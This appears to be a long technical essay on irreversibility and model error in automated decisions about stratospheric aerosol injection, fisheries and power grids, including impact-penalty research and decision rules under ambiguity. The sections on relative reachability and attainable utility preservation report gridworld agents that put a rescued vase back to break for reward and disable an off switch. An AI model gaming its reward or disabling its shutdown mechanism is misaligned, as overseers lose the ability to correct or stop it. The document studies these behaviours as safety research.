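A society that expects to learn more about the climate might emit less now, to avoid permanent warming, or invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting the money. Kolstad (1996) describes both effects in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, and economists disagree about which is usually stronger. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollutant is permanent. In that model, faster learning lowers initial emissions if controlling them has no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them if some of the cost is sunk.

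Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found a weaker case for early emissions cuts. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein had derived sufficient conditions for determining whether better future information calls for a more flexible choice today. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet these conditions, so the general theory does not settle the question. In a working paper of the same title, they added uncertainty and learning to an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of learning meant society should cut emissions less now. Irreversibility matters only if bad news would make people want to undo more of their past emissions than they can. If they could respond to bad news with steep cuts from then on, they would have less reason to make those cuts in advance.

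Attitudes to risk matter as well. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later. In one common family of preferences, expected scientific progress favours consuming more now if the value of an extra unit of consumption falls more than in proportion as people get richer.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the older view in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argued that two conditions other economists had presented as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so a model can fail them and still favour flexibility. When they changed one benefit function in a published counterexample, the effect reappeared even though the supposedly necessary condition still failed. They regarded the two real exceptions they examined as "somewhat special" and probably unimportant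 in practice. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that the effect rarely holds, but it doesn't refute Ulph and Ulph's numerical result, which came from a climate model and not from a failed condition.

The prospect of learning more is therefore not enough to decide for or against stratospheric aerosol injection. An advisory system should calculate and show the permanent losses from deploying and those from delaying. There may also be intermediate options, such as permission to deploy for a limited time. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which uses a stochastic model of climate and the economy, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility. Similarly, a permission that expires leaves more room to learn than one that lasts until someone revokes it.

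### Relative reachability

Designers can also build a measure of irreversibility into a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns to maximise a score called the reward. They usually do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the state the agent produces differs more from a baseline, the state it should have left alone.

The simplest penalty asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once an agent has done something irreversible, it has no reason to avoid doing more. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. They first define the reachability of state y from state x:

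R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, such as 0.99, that makes slow routes count for less. If y is out of reach, R is zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max[R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0]

In a simple example, a fish stock can be healthy, low or collapsed, and each step is one year. Fishing can move the stock down one level a year. A low stock takes ten years to become healthy again, and a collapsed stock never recovers. The baseline is healthy. Fishing the stock down to low reduces the reachability of "healthy" from 1 to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Averaging this loss over the three states gives a penalty of 0.03. A collapse makes both "healthy" and "low" unreachable, for a penalty of 0.66, about twenty times as large. The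 penalty therefore reflects both how long recovery takes and how much can never be recovered.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocked the way to a goal. The agent could take a short route that pushed the box into a corner permanently, or a longer one that let it be moved back. Agents took the short route under the simple return-to-baseline penalty, but the longer one under relative reachability.

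Other tests showed how much an agent's behaviour depends on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent removed a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but it caused another problem when the agent's job was to rescue a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so some versions rescued it, collected the reward and put it back to break. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, prevented both behaviours.

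### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals later:

AUP reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. The designer doesn't have to include the correct goal in the set. An action that wrecks expensive equipment limits many things the agent can do, so it will probably affect some of the goals in the set.

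The experiments used 30 randomly generated goals and five gridworlds. The five tests checked whether an agent avoided pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and interfering with a harmless process. An AUP agent that had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead passed all five. Relative reachability failed on the off switch and the vase when its baseline was a world where the agent had never acted. In other runs, as few as five random goals produced cautious behaviour.

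The off-switch result comes from penalising gains as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do later, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. But an AUP agent that learned by trial and error, without the model, disabled the switch at normal settings of λ because it compared only the next step and shutdown came later. In fisheries and SAI, damage may take years to appear, so a penalty of this kind is no more reliable than the model's long-range predictions.

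### Where the measures fail on real systems

These worlds were tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states. If each of the Zhangjiagang grid's 100 or so lines can be open or closed, the grid has about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, possible combinations, even before counting voltages. AUP needs only a manageable set of goals, and by 2020 researchers had extended it to more complex simulated environments.

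A harder problem is that doing nothing may be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a driver on a highway, who will probably crash if they do nothing. The stepwise baseline gives inaction a penalty of zero by definition. In the tenth year of an SAI programme, inaction would mean stopping injection, which risks termination shock. AUP would put no penalty on stopping abruptly and a large one on continuing, because the two lead to very different climates. The designer could define the default as last year's injection, but would then need other evidence that last year's injection was safe. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

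The penalties can also block recovery. Suppose an agent starts work when a fish stock is depleted and is penalized for any change in what it could achieve relative to that baseline. The penalty grows as the stock recovers, so the agent has an incentive to recommend catches that keep the stock low. A stepwise baseline removes the penalty for recovery that would happen anyway. But if the default is last year's quota, closing the fishery to speed up recovery still counts as a large impact.

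Relative reachability has a similar fault because it gives every state equal weight. In the fish example, a reform that made collapse permanently impossible would receive a penalty of 0.33, half the penalty for causing a collapse. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them. That would fix this case, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and part of the method's original appeal was that it avoided a long list of human judgements.

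Weather creates a different difficulty because it is chaotic, so almost any action eventually changes every later storm. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with a strong penalty may then do nothing, while one with a weak penalty may cause real harm that the measure does not distinguish from harmless variation. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two particular histories, though in 2021 they knew of no penalty method that did this. Climate scientists already compare groups of simulations in this way, so the idea suits SAI.

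The designer must also choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour, so this search should take place only in simulation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a more systematic method that adjusts λ during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee could be useful for thousands of routine switching orders, but it offers little protection for a decision that people make once, such as whether to begin a decade of SAI.

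Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person, instead of subtracting it from the score. This is a better use of these measures in grids, fisheries and SAI research, because an expert can recognise that a large change is a fish stock recovering, while the formula would penalise the agent for it. Actions that have to happen within seconds leave no time to ask, so the designer needs to classify them beforehand.

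## Finding out how wrong the model may be

Classifying an action beforehand relies on a model that predicts what the action will do. Such predictions go wrong for four main reasons, and the one-box climate model can illustrate them all:

- Parameter error: a number in the equation is wrong, such as λ = 1.2 when the true value is 0.8.
- Structural error: the equation leaves something out. The box has no deep ocean, so no single value of C gives the right speed of warming both in the first decade and over the next three centuries.
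- Measurement error: the data are wrong. If thermometers read 0.2 °C too low, a feedback controller will hold the planet 0.2 °C above its target.
- Emulator error: the fast model differs from the slow one it imitates.

An emulator's errors and its parent model's errors need separate tests. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that an emulator that stands in for a climate model also reproduces that model's biases. Comparing the two therefore measures only the emulator's error.

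### Why an optimiser finds a model's errors

A small error may do little harm when people use a model to evaluate one plan they already had, but it does more harm when a program uses the model to search for the best plan. Suppose that each of 100 SAI plans would really miss its temperature target by 0.5 °C, and that the emulator's prediction of each miss is off by a random amount, typically 0.1 °C. The program picks the plan with the smallest predicted miss, which will be about 0.25 °C on average. That plan looks better than the others only because the emulator's error was most favourable for it. With 1,000 plans, the smallest predicted miss falls to about 0.18 °C, while the real one is still 0.5 °C.

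Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article, which *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) cites when discussing designs chosen with a fitted model. Real errors are usually worse than the random ones in this example because they cluster where data are scarce. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that the data may barely cover the region containing the best solutions, so the search can move into conditions where the model is unreliable.

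Circuit designers have run into the same problem. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing tiny components for radio chips, uses "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target on the fitted model but misses it badly in the full physical simulation. This can happen even when the fitted model did well on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of its training. Testing on a random sample of held-out cases is therefore weak protection, because an optimiser does not choose its cases at random. Designers also need to run the full model on the strategy the optimiser picked.

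### CIDER, one step at a time

*A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) presents an emulator of SAI that is simple enough to check piece by piece. The user specifies greenhouse gas forcing and the amount of sulphur dioxide injected over time at any of seven latitudes from 60° N to 60° S. CIDER then estimates temperature, rainfall and evaporation across the globe in a few seconds or less on a laptop.

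It first calculates aerosol optical depth, a measure of how strongly the particle layer blocks light. Each month's injection adds some depth, which then decays:

g(t) = β exp(−(α + γq)t)

Here t is the number of months since the injection and q is the injection rate. β sets the size of the effect, and α sets how fast it fades. γ makes it fade faster when the injection is larger, which is a simple way to allow for particles that grow larger and fall out sooner. CIDER multiplies g by the amount injected and adds up what remains from every earlier month. Under steady injection the total settles near βq/(α + γq), so doubling the injection less than doubles the depth. For example, if γq starts at a quarter of α, doubling q raises the depth by 67%.

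CIDER next converts optical depth and greenhouse forcing into changes in global temperature. It again adds up responses to past months, but with an equation in which heat spreads into an ocean of unlimited depth. The simulated temperature therefore keeps changing long after the one-box model would have settled.

CIDER estimates regional changes by pattern scaling, as Reflective's online simulator does, but it uses a separate map for each injection latitude and one for greenhouse gases. Suppose greenhouse gases warm the globe by 2 °C and a region by 1.2 times as much, while injection at 30° N cools the globe by 0.4 °C and the region by 1.5 times as much. The region's net warming is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 °C. Adding the maps this way assumes that the effects do not interact.

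Farley and colleagues fitted CIDER separately to two full climate models, the American CESM2 and the British UKESM1. Most of the training runs injected 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at a single latitude for 35 years. They tested it on held-out CESM2 runs with injection at four latitudes. When the target was 1.0 °C above the pre-industrial level, CIDER's typical error in global temperature was 0.075 °C, less than the year-to-year variation of 0.12 °C. It underestimated the cooling by 13% when the target was 1.5 °C and overestimated it by 8% when the target was 0.5 °C. Its errors grew as the amount of cooling got further from that in the training runs. An optimiser that used CIDER to plan large coolings would therefore overestimate how much the injections cool, compared with CESM2.

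In a harder test, Farley and colleagues fed CIDER and CESM2 the same injections from a scenario with three actors who do not coordinate at first. One injects at 60° N from 2035 to cool the Arctic. Another injects at the equator from 2040 to lower global temperature, and stops abruptly in 2053 after reaching 13 million tonnes a year. The third injects at 30° S from 2042 to restore the balance of temperature between the hemispheres. After the equatorial programme ends, the other two gradually move to a joint programme. Neither model had a feedback controller to correct drift. CIDER matched CESM2 well on optical depth, global and Arctic temperature, and global rainfall. But it made the north too warm relative to the south, and that difference influences where the tropical rain belt lies.

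This is a good result for conditions so unlike the training runs, but it measures only the emulator's error, because CESM2 supplied both the training data and the results used to test the emulator.

CIDER reproduced UKESM1's global temperature in the held-out run, but probably because two errors cancelled out. It overestimated the optical depth and underestimated the climate's response to it. To use invented numbers, an optical depth 25% too high and a response 20% too weak would give exactly the right cooling. Farley and colleagues warn that the errors may stop cancelling further into the future. They could find them because they could inspect each step, which would be much harder with a neural network that predicts temperature directly from injection.

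CIDER does not represent how SAI would change the seasons or the difference between day and night, so its output could miss a drier growing season. It does not represent natural variability either. Users can add some from a pre-industrial simulation, but this assumes that the statistics of variability never change. CIDER also does not separately treat the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. The training runs started at full injection, so the maps include the effect of a sudden start on this circulation and have errors in the North Atlantic when injection increases gradually. Farley and colleagues recommend CIDER for exploring scenarios and deciding which ones to run in a full model, not for detailed studies of impacts.

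### A cooling strategy found by an optimiser

In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) went further and used an optimiser to design the cooling. They ran it with JAX-GCM, a physics-based model of the atmosphere that can compute gradients, which indicate how much the result would change with a small change in each input. They warmed the whole ocean surface by 4 °C and used the optimiser to cool five bands of ocean, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° in each hemisphere. For each 8-day segment, it set the cooling in each band to bring land temperatures as close as possible to those of the unwarmed climate. Over ten two-year runs, the cooling removed an average of 92.3% of the warming over land.

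The segments have to be short because weather is chaotic. Dubey and colleagues compared the computed gradients with the effect of actually changing each band by 1 °C and running the model again. The correlation was 0.91 over 7 days and 0.87 over 14, but only 0.49 over 28. In a run with 30-day segments, noise exceeded the useful signal in 20 of 24 segments. That run still removed 95% of the warming, with a slightly different score. A good final result is therefore poor evidence that the gradients were sound, so designers should test the gradients separately.

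The choice of score mattered as much as the gradients. When the optimiser was scored only on matching the average land temperature, it removed slightly more of the warming, 93.2%, but concentrated the cooling at the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. When it was scored on matching the regional pattern of temperature, rainfall largely recovered too, although it was not in the score. Dubey and colleagues conclude that designers should evaluate a strategy on variables that are not in the score.

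They then replayed the strategy for one year, without optimising it again, in two other models. LUCIE is an AI emulator trained on a reconstruction of past weather, and NeuralGCM is the partly physics-based model that the Edinburgh project plans to adapt. For comparison, they also cooled all five bands equally by 4 °C. Dubey and colleagues report ratios of squared errors, and taking square roots gives the share of the original regional error over land that remained:

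| Model | Temperature error left, learned strategy | Temperature error left, equal cooling | Rainfall error left, learned strategy | Rainfall error left, equal cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 20% | 24% | 37% | 44% |
| NeuralGCM | 21% | 31% | 71% | 95% |
| LUCIE | 66% | 112% | 75% | 100% |

The learned strategy beat equal cooling in every model. Its effect on temperature transferred almost fully to NeuralGCM, but much of its benefit for rainfall did not, so some of that benefit probably depends on details of JAX-GCM. In LUCIE, the learned strategy left two-thirds of the temperature error, and equal cooling made the temperature pattern worse than no cooling. LUCIE responds oddly to the warming itself, with its land warming by only 1.8 °C, compared with 3.8 °C in JAX-GCM and 3.9 °C in NeuralGCM.

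### How much agreement between models shows

JAX-GCM uses NeuralGCM's core, the part that calculates large-scale air movements, so the two models' close agreement on temperature is weaker evidence than agreement between models that different teams built from scratch. LUCIE is more independent, but its weak warming over land makes it the least credible check of the three.

Averaging models helps less when they share errors. Averaging two models with errors of equal size cuts the typical error by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 5% if they have a correlation of 0.8. Even averaging 100 such correlated models would cut it by only about 10%. Dubey and colleagues also cite evidence against assuming that strategies transfer between models. In earlier work, other researchers optimised the same SAI objectives in two versions of one climate model and got substantially different strategies.

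A larger omission is that none of the three models includes aerosol or an ocean that adjusts, because Dubey and colleagues prescribed the sea temperatures directly. Real particles would drift between latitudes, and nobody could set the cooling in five bands of ocean independently. The 92.3% measures how well the optimisation method works on an idealised problem, as Dubey and colleagues acknowledge, and does not estimate what SAI could achieve. The 8-day schedule is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because holding each band at its average cooling worked about as well.

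AI emulators trained on past weather have particular difficulty with warmer climates. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that there is only one historical record of the climate's slow response, in which greenhouse gases and other influences changed together. A model trained on that record can learn correlations that fail in a different climate. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, the models' results differed far more with the ocean warmed by 2 or 4 °C than under historical conditions. Some models did not reproduce the extra warming over land that physics-based models predict.

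Even a model that matches the historical record may be wrong. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) tested eight emulators that received only sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Most reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, although nothing in their inputs could have caused it. One reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only during the years it was trained on. These results are worrying for SAI, which would act in the stratosphere.

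Even agreement between different types of model can be misleading. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) found that neither the AI models it tested nor physics-based ones captured the recent drying of the American Southwest.

### How the northern cod estimates went wrong

Fisheries are the clearest case of measurement error causing lasting damage. The northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Scientists estimated the stock's size partly from commercial catch rates, the amount of fish caught for a given effort. Catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, because crews look for places where fish are still plentiful.

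Survey data show how this could hide a decline. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of survey tows that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992. But the share that caught over 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Crews could still find dense groups of cod while most of the area emptied, and cod became easier to catch as the stock shrank.

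In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) describe a similar effect on a larger scale. In the early 1990s about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south, at four times the density of the 1980s, while numbers fell in the north. Catch rates and the estimates from acoustic and trawl surveys all rose in the south while the whole stock declined. Rose and colleagues argue that the fish had moved south, whereas the study of survey tows found no such shift. In either case, good catches in one area were a poor guide to the size of the whole stock.

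Suppose catch rates vary with the square root of stock size. If the stock falls by 75%, the catch rate falls by only half. Scientists who assume the two are proportional will think there are twice as many fish as there are, and a quota meant to take 20% of the stock will take 40%.

Researchers still disagree about how much this error contributed to the collapse. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* notes that some of the supposed lessons have not been checked against data, and re-examines this one. Conditions in the sea also changed. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991, when the water was extremely cold. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 a year around 1992–94. At that rate, only 8% of adult cod would survive a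 year even without fishing, compared with at least two-thirds before. A model that assumed constant natural mortality would have had a structural error as well as any error in the data.

Canada imposed a moratorium on northern cod fishing in 1992, though some inshore fishing continued. The spawning stock reached its lowest level in 1995. Commercial fishing reopened only in 2024, when a revised assessment method and a revised danger limit moved the stock out of the "critical" zone. Fisheries and Oceans Canada put the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the danger limit, and the department estimates a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy" zone. The government then raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

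Oceana Canada, a conservation group, argues in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) that the "healthy" label comes largely from changed reference points and not from a meaningful increase in cod. The group is partly right. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says that lower reference points have tended to improve the stock's status by more than the change in biomass supports. But in its latest assessment, the department also estimates that the spawning stock grew by about 60% between 2024 and 2026, which is a meaningful increase if correct.

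The assessment still has a problem with conflicting data. Scientists tag cod and ask crews to return the tags. Crews have been catching more fish, but tag returns have not increased, so the tagging data indicate less fishing than the catch reports and surveys do. Because of this conflict, scientists repeatedly revised the estimated stock size. They made the estimates stable by temporarily excluding tagging data from 2020 onwards, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate, and the missing tags remain unexplained. If an automated assessment program dropped conflicting data to improve its fit, a person would need to review that decision.

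### Errors in a grid operator's picture

Grid operators get new readings every few seconds, but meters are imperfect and do not cover everything. A program called a state estimator calculates the voltages and flows that best fit the available readings. It usually does this by minimising

Σ (reading − calculated value)² ÷ (typical meter error)²

Suppose meters show 100 MW entering a substation and 60 and 45 MW leaving it on two lines. Ignoring losses, the outgoing readings total 5 MW too much to match the incoming one. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 101.7 MW entering and 58.3 and 43.3 MW leaving. A mismatch much larger than the usual meter error would suggest that a meter was faulty. With only two of the three meters, the estimator would calculate the missing flow from the other two and could not detect a fault.

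The estimator also needs correct data on which switches are open. If its data show a line in service that has tripped, it may spread the resulting mismatch over many good readings or fail to find a solution. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, the state estimator of the Midwest's reliability coordinator was not working for much of the afternoon, initially because it had the wrong status for a line. A learned controller that takes its inputs from the estimator would act on the same errors, possibly every five minutes.

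Simulators can also be wrong about how equipment behaves. A simulator may assume that a plant stays connected up to a certain voltage when the plant's real protection settings disconnect it at a lower one. A simulator with that fault would have missed the cascade in the Iberian blackout.

An optimiser can make this kind of error more dangerous. The Jiangsu voltage program was scored on reducing losses while keeping voltages below 1.07 times nominal. Delivering the same power at 1.07 instead of 1.00 times nominal voltage cuts line losses by about 13%, so this scoring favours voltages near the upper limit, where a wrong protection setting would matter. Engineers can look for these errors by replaying recorded disturbances in the simulator and comparing each plant's simulated behaviour with what it did.

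### Tests to run before trusting a strategy

1. Try held-out scenarios that differ in kind from the training data, as the three uncoordinated actors did for CIDER. Run the optimiser's chosen strategy in the full model, and check variables that were not in its score. It also helps to test cause and effect directly. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) warmed small patches of ocean in an AI emulator to see how much heat the planet would radiate. The emulator's map of responses made physical sense, but it probably underestimated the response to historical warming.

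2. Replay the strategy, without optimising it again, in a second model that is as independent as possible. Before counting the result as confirmation, list the code, training data and physical assumptions that the two models share. If the strategy works in only one of them, designers should find out why before they use it.

3. Perturb the parameters over their plausible range, several at a time. Baur, Akherati and colleagues (2026), in *AIDE-SAI*, describe 160 simulations of the Pinatubo eruption that vary 16 parameters, including the height of the injection and the rate at which particles settle. The aim is to find the values that best match observations of the eruption. Where several combinations match about equally well, a designer should test the strategy on all of them. Equal errors can also have unequal effects. In the one-box model with fixed cooling, a λ 0.4 lower than planners assumed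 makes warming 0.75 °C higher, but a λ 0.4 higher makes it less than 0.4 °C lower.

4. Install a detector for unfamiliar conditions, and decide in advance what the system will do when it goes off. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses a simple one. It measures how far a proposed design is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data, and the optimiser may not choose any design beyond a fixed distance. An SAI emulator could apply the same rule to injection rates and latitudes, and a grid controller to voltages and flows. The detector can respond only to variables it receives, however. One that monitored only cod catch rates in the south would have had no information about the decline in the north.

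## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unknown

Even when a strategy passes all of these tests, the designer may have two models that fit the evidence about equally well but predict different outcomes. Someone then needs a decision rule, a formula for choosing an action based on the predictions. The well-known rules often lead to different choices, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a government is choosing among no SAI, moderate injection and full injection. In model A, injection cools the planet with few side effects. In model B, it does serious harm. The numbers are losses in a common unit, including damage from warming, so lower is better.

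| Action | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10 | 8 |
| Moderate injection | 5 | 11 |
| Full injection | 1 | 20 |

### Expected utility

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. In terms of losses, the planner picks the action with the lowest value of

p × (loss under A) + (1 − p) × (loss under B)

where p is the probability that A is right. If p is 80%, full injection scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, moderate injection 6.2 and no injection 9.6, so the planner injects at full strength.

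In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a single set of probabilities. His theorem does not determine which probabilities a planner should use. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) defend Savage's approach against its rivals but accept that it leaves open what makes a belief reasonable.

It often helps to calculate the break-even values of p instead. Full injection has the lowest expected loss if p is above 69%, moderate injection if p is between 37.5% and 69%, and no injection if p is below 37.5%. A panel that could not defend an estimate of 80% might still agree on whether p is above 69%.

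### Maxmin expected utility and smooth ambiguity

A planner who rejects probabilities altogether can compare the worst cases, which are 10, 11 and 20, and choose no injection. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis for a less extreme rule, maxmin expected utility. The planner starts with a set C of probabilities that all seem reasonable and values each action at its lowest expected utility over the set:

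V(action) = min over P in C of E_P[utility]

The planner then picks the action with the highest V, which is the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss. If p could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the worst-case expected losses are 9.8 for no injection, 8 for moderate and 10.5 for full, so the planner chooses moderate injection.

The option the rule favours depends on the set of probabilities. If the top of the range stays at 90%, the rule favours no injection when the bottom is below 20%, moderate injection when it is between 20% and 69%, and full injection when it is above 69%. Two teams using the same rule and the same loss table could therefore give opposite advice because one of them included estimates from more pessimistic experts.

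Much of the support for maxmin comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) discusses a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. If every bet pays the same prize, a person may prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". The first choice implies that red is less likely than black, and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability fits both. Maxmin fits both because each preferred bet has known odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call aversion to ambiguity ubiquitous in the real world, but it may still be a poor guide for an AI.

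Maxmin ignores everything except the worst member of the set. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take all the members into account by giving each set of probabilities P a weight μ(P):

V(action) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[utility])

The function φ increases with expected utility. If it flattens as expected utility rises, the planner is averse to ambiguity, because gains at the top count for less than losses at the bottom. Suppose the planner gives a weight of 25% to p = 0.5 and 75% to p = 0.9, which average to 0.8. The expected loss from full injection is 10.5 if p = 0.5 and 2.9 if p = 0.9, while the expected loss from moderate injection is 8 and 5.6 respectively. Simple averaging favours full injection, as before. Cubing each expected loss before averaging gives 308 for full injection and 260 for moderate, which favours moderate injection.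 Squaring the losses instead would still favour full injection.

Klibanoff and colleagues say their model separates how ambiguous the situation is (μ) from how much the planner dislikes ambiguity (φ). Epstein (2010) disputes this separation with three more thought experiments in *Three Paradoxes for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*. In practice, the designer has to supply both the weights (μ) and the curve (φ), and scientists cannot determine whether the curve should be a square or a cube by measuring the stratosphere.

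### Minimax regret

Savage also described a rule, in 1951, that needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between an action's loss and the lowest loss anyone could have achieved had they known which model was right:

regret(action, model) = loss(action, model) − lowest loss under that model

The planner picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. Injecting nothing has a regret of 9 under A and 0 under B. Moderate injection has regrets of 4 and 3, and full injection has regrets of 0 and 12. The maximums are 9, 4 and 12, so the planner picks moderate injection.

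*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) applies the rule to energy scenarios and explains its advantage over comparing worst cases. A single scenario in which every option is expensive can decide a worst-case analysis, even if the scenario is unlikely and the options hardly differ within it. Regret removes that effect by subtracting the lowest loss in each scenario. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economy, likewise calls maxmin "often too conservative" and describes regret as less conservative.

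However, regret depends on which options are listed. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth option that loses 25 under A and only 1 under B. Its maximum regret is 24, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best achievable loss under B from 8 to 1, which raises the maximum regret of moderate injection to 10 and leaves that of no injection at 9, so the recommendation changes from moderate injection to no injection. An AI system that generates the list of options could therefore change the advice without altering any number in the original table.

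### Robust control and robust decision making

Engineers often have one model they mostly trust. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, an engineering method for this situation, to economic decisions. The planner considers other probabilities q as well as the reference probabilities p, but charges a penalty for moving away from the reference:

score(action) = max over q of {E_q[loss] − θ × D(q, p)}

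D is relative entropy, Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero when q and p are the same. A lower θ means the planner trusts the reference less. Suppose the reference gives A an 80% chance and θ is 10. For full injection, the worst q raises the chance of B from 20% to 63%, and the score is 8.6. Moderate injection has the lowest score, 6.5. Full injection scores lowest when θ is 30, and no injection scores lowest when θ is 0.5. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) describes a closely related version that caps D instead of penalising it.

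Robust control is a good way to allow for a reference model that is somewhat wrong. It does not protect against outcomes to which the reference model assigns zero probability, because the relative entropy D is infinite for any alternative model q that includes them. If a grid simulator cannot produce an overvoltage cascade, no value of the robustness parameter θ will make a controller prepare for one.

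Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, which is a procedure more than a formula. Analysts simulate each strategy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the strategy and show decision-makers the remaining trade-offs. One possible score is

share of futures in which the loss stays below an acceptable limit

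With a limit of 12 in the example, full injection fails under B and the other two options always pass. The analysts might then look for an early sign of B and design a programme that stops when it appears. The procedure assumes that the simulated futures include the ones that matter and that someone has the authority to decide what loss is acceptable. Some writers use the name more loosely, and the 2025 review also applies it to maxmin and minimax regret.

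### Robust planning over many years

Controllers make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the possible states, the actions, the reward for each step and the probability of moving from one state to another. A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values.

Two papers from 2005 showed how to solve such problems. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs still hold if the sets have a property called rectangularity. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, solved them with a variant of dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. The central equation is

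V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward the planner can guarantee from state s. The action is a, s′ is the next state, r is the reward for the step, and γ discounts later rewards. The computer starts with a guess for V, calculates the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as the new guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, 90 sweeps reduce it to below 1% of its starting value.

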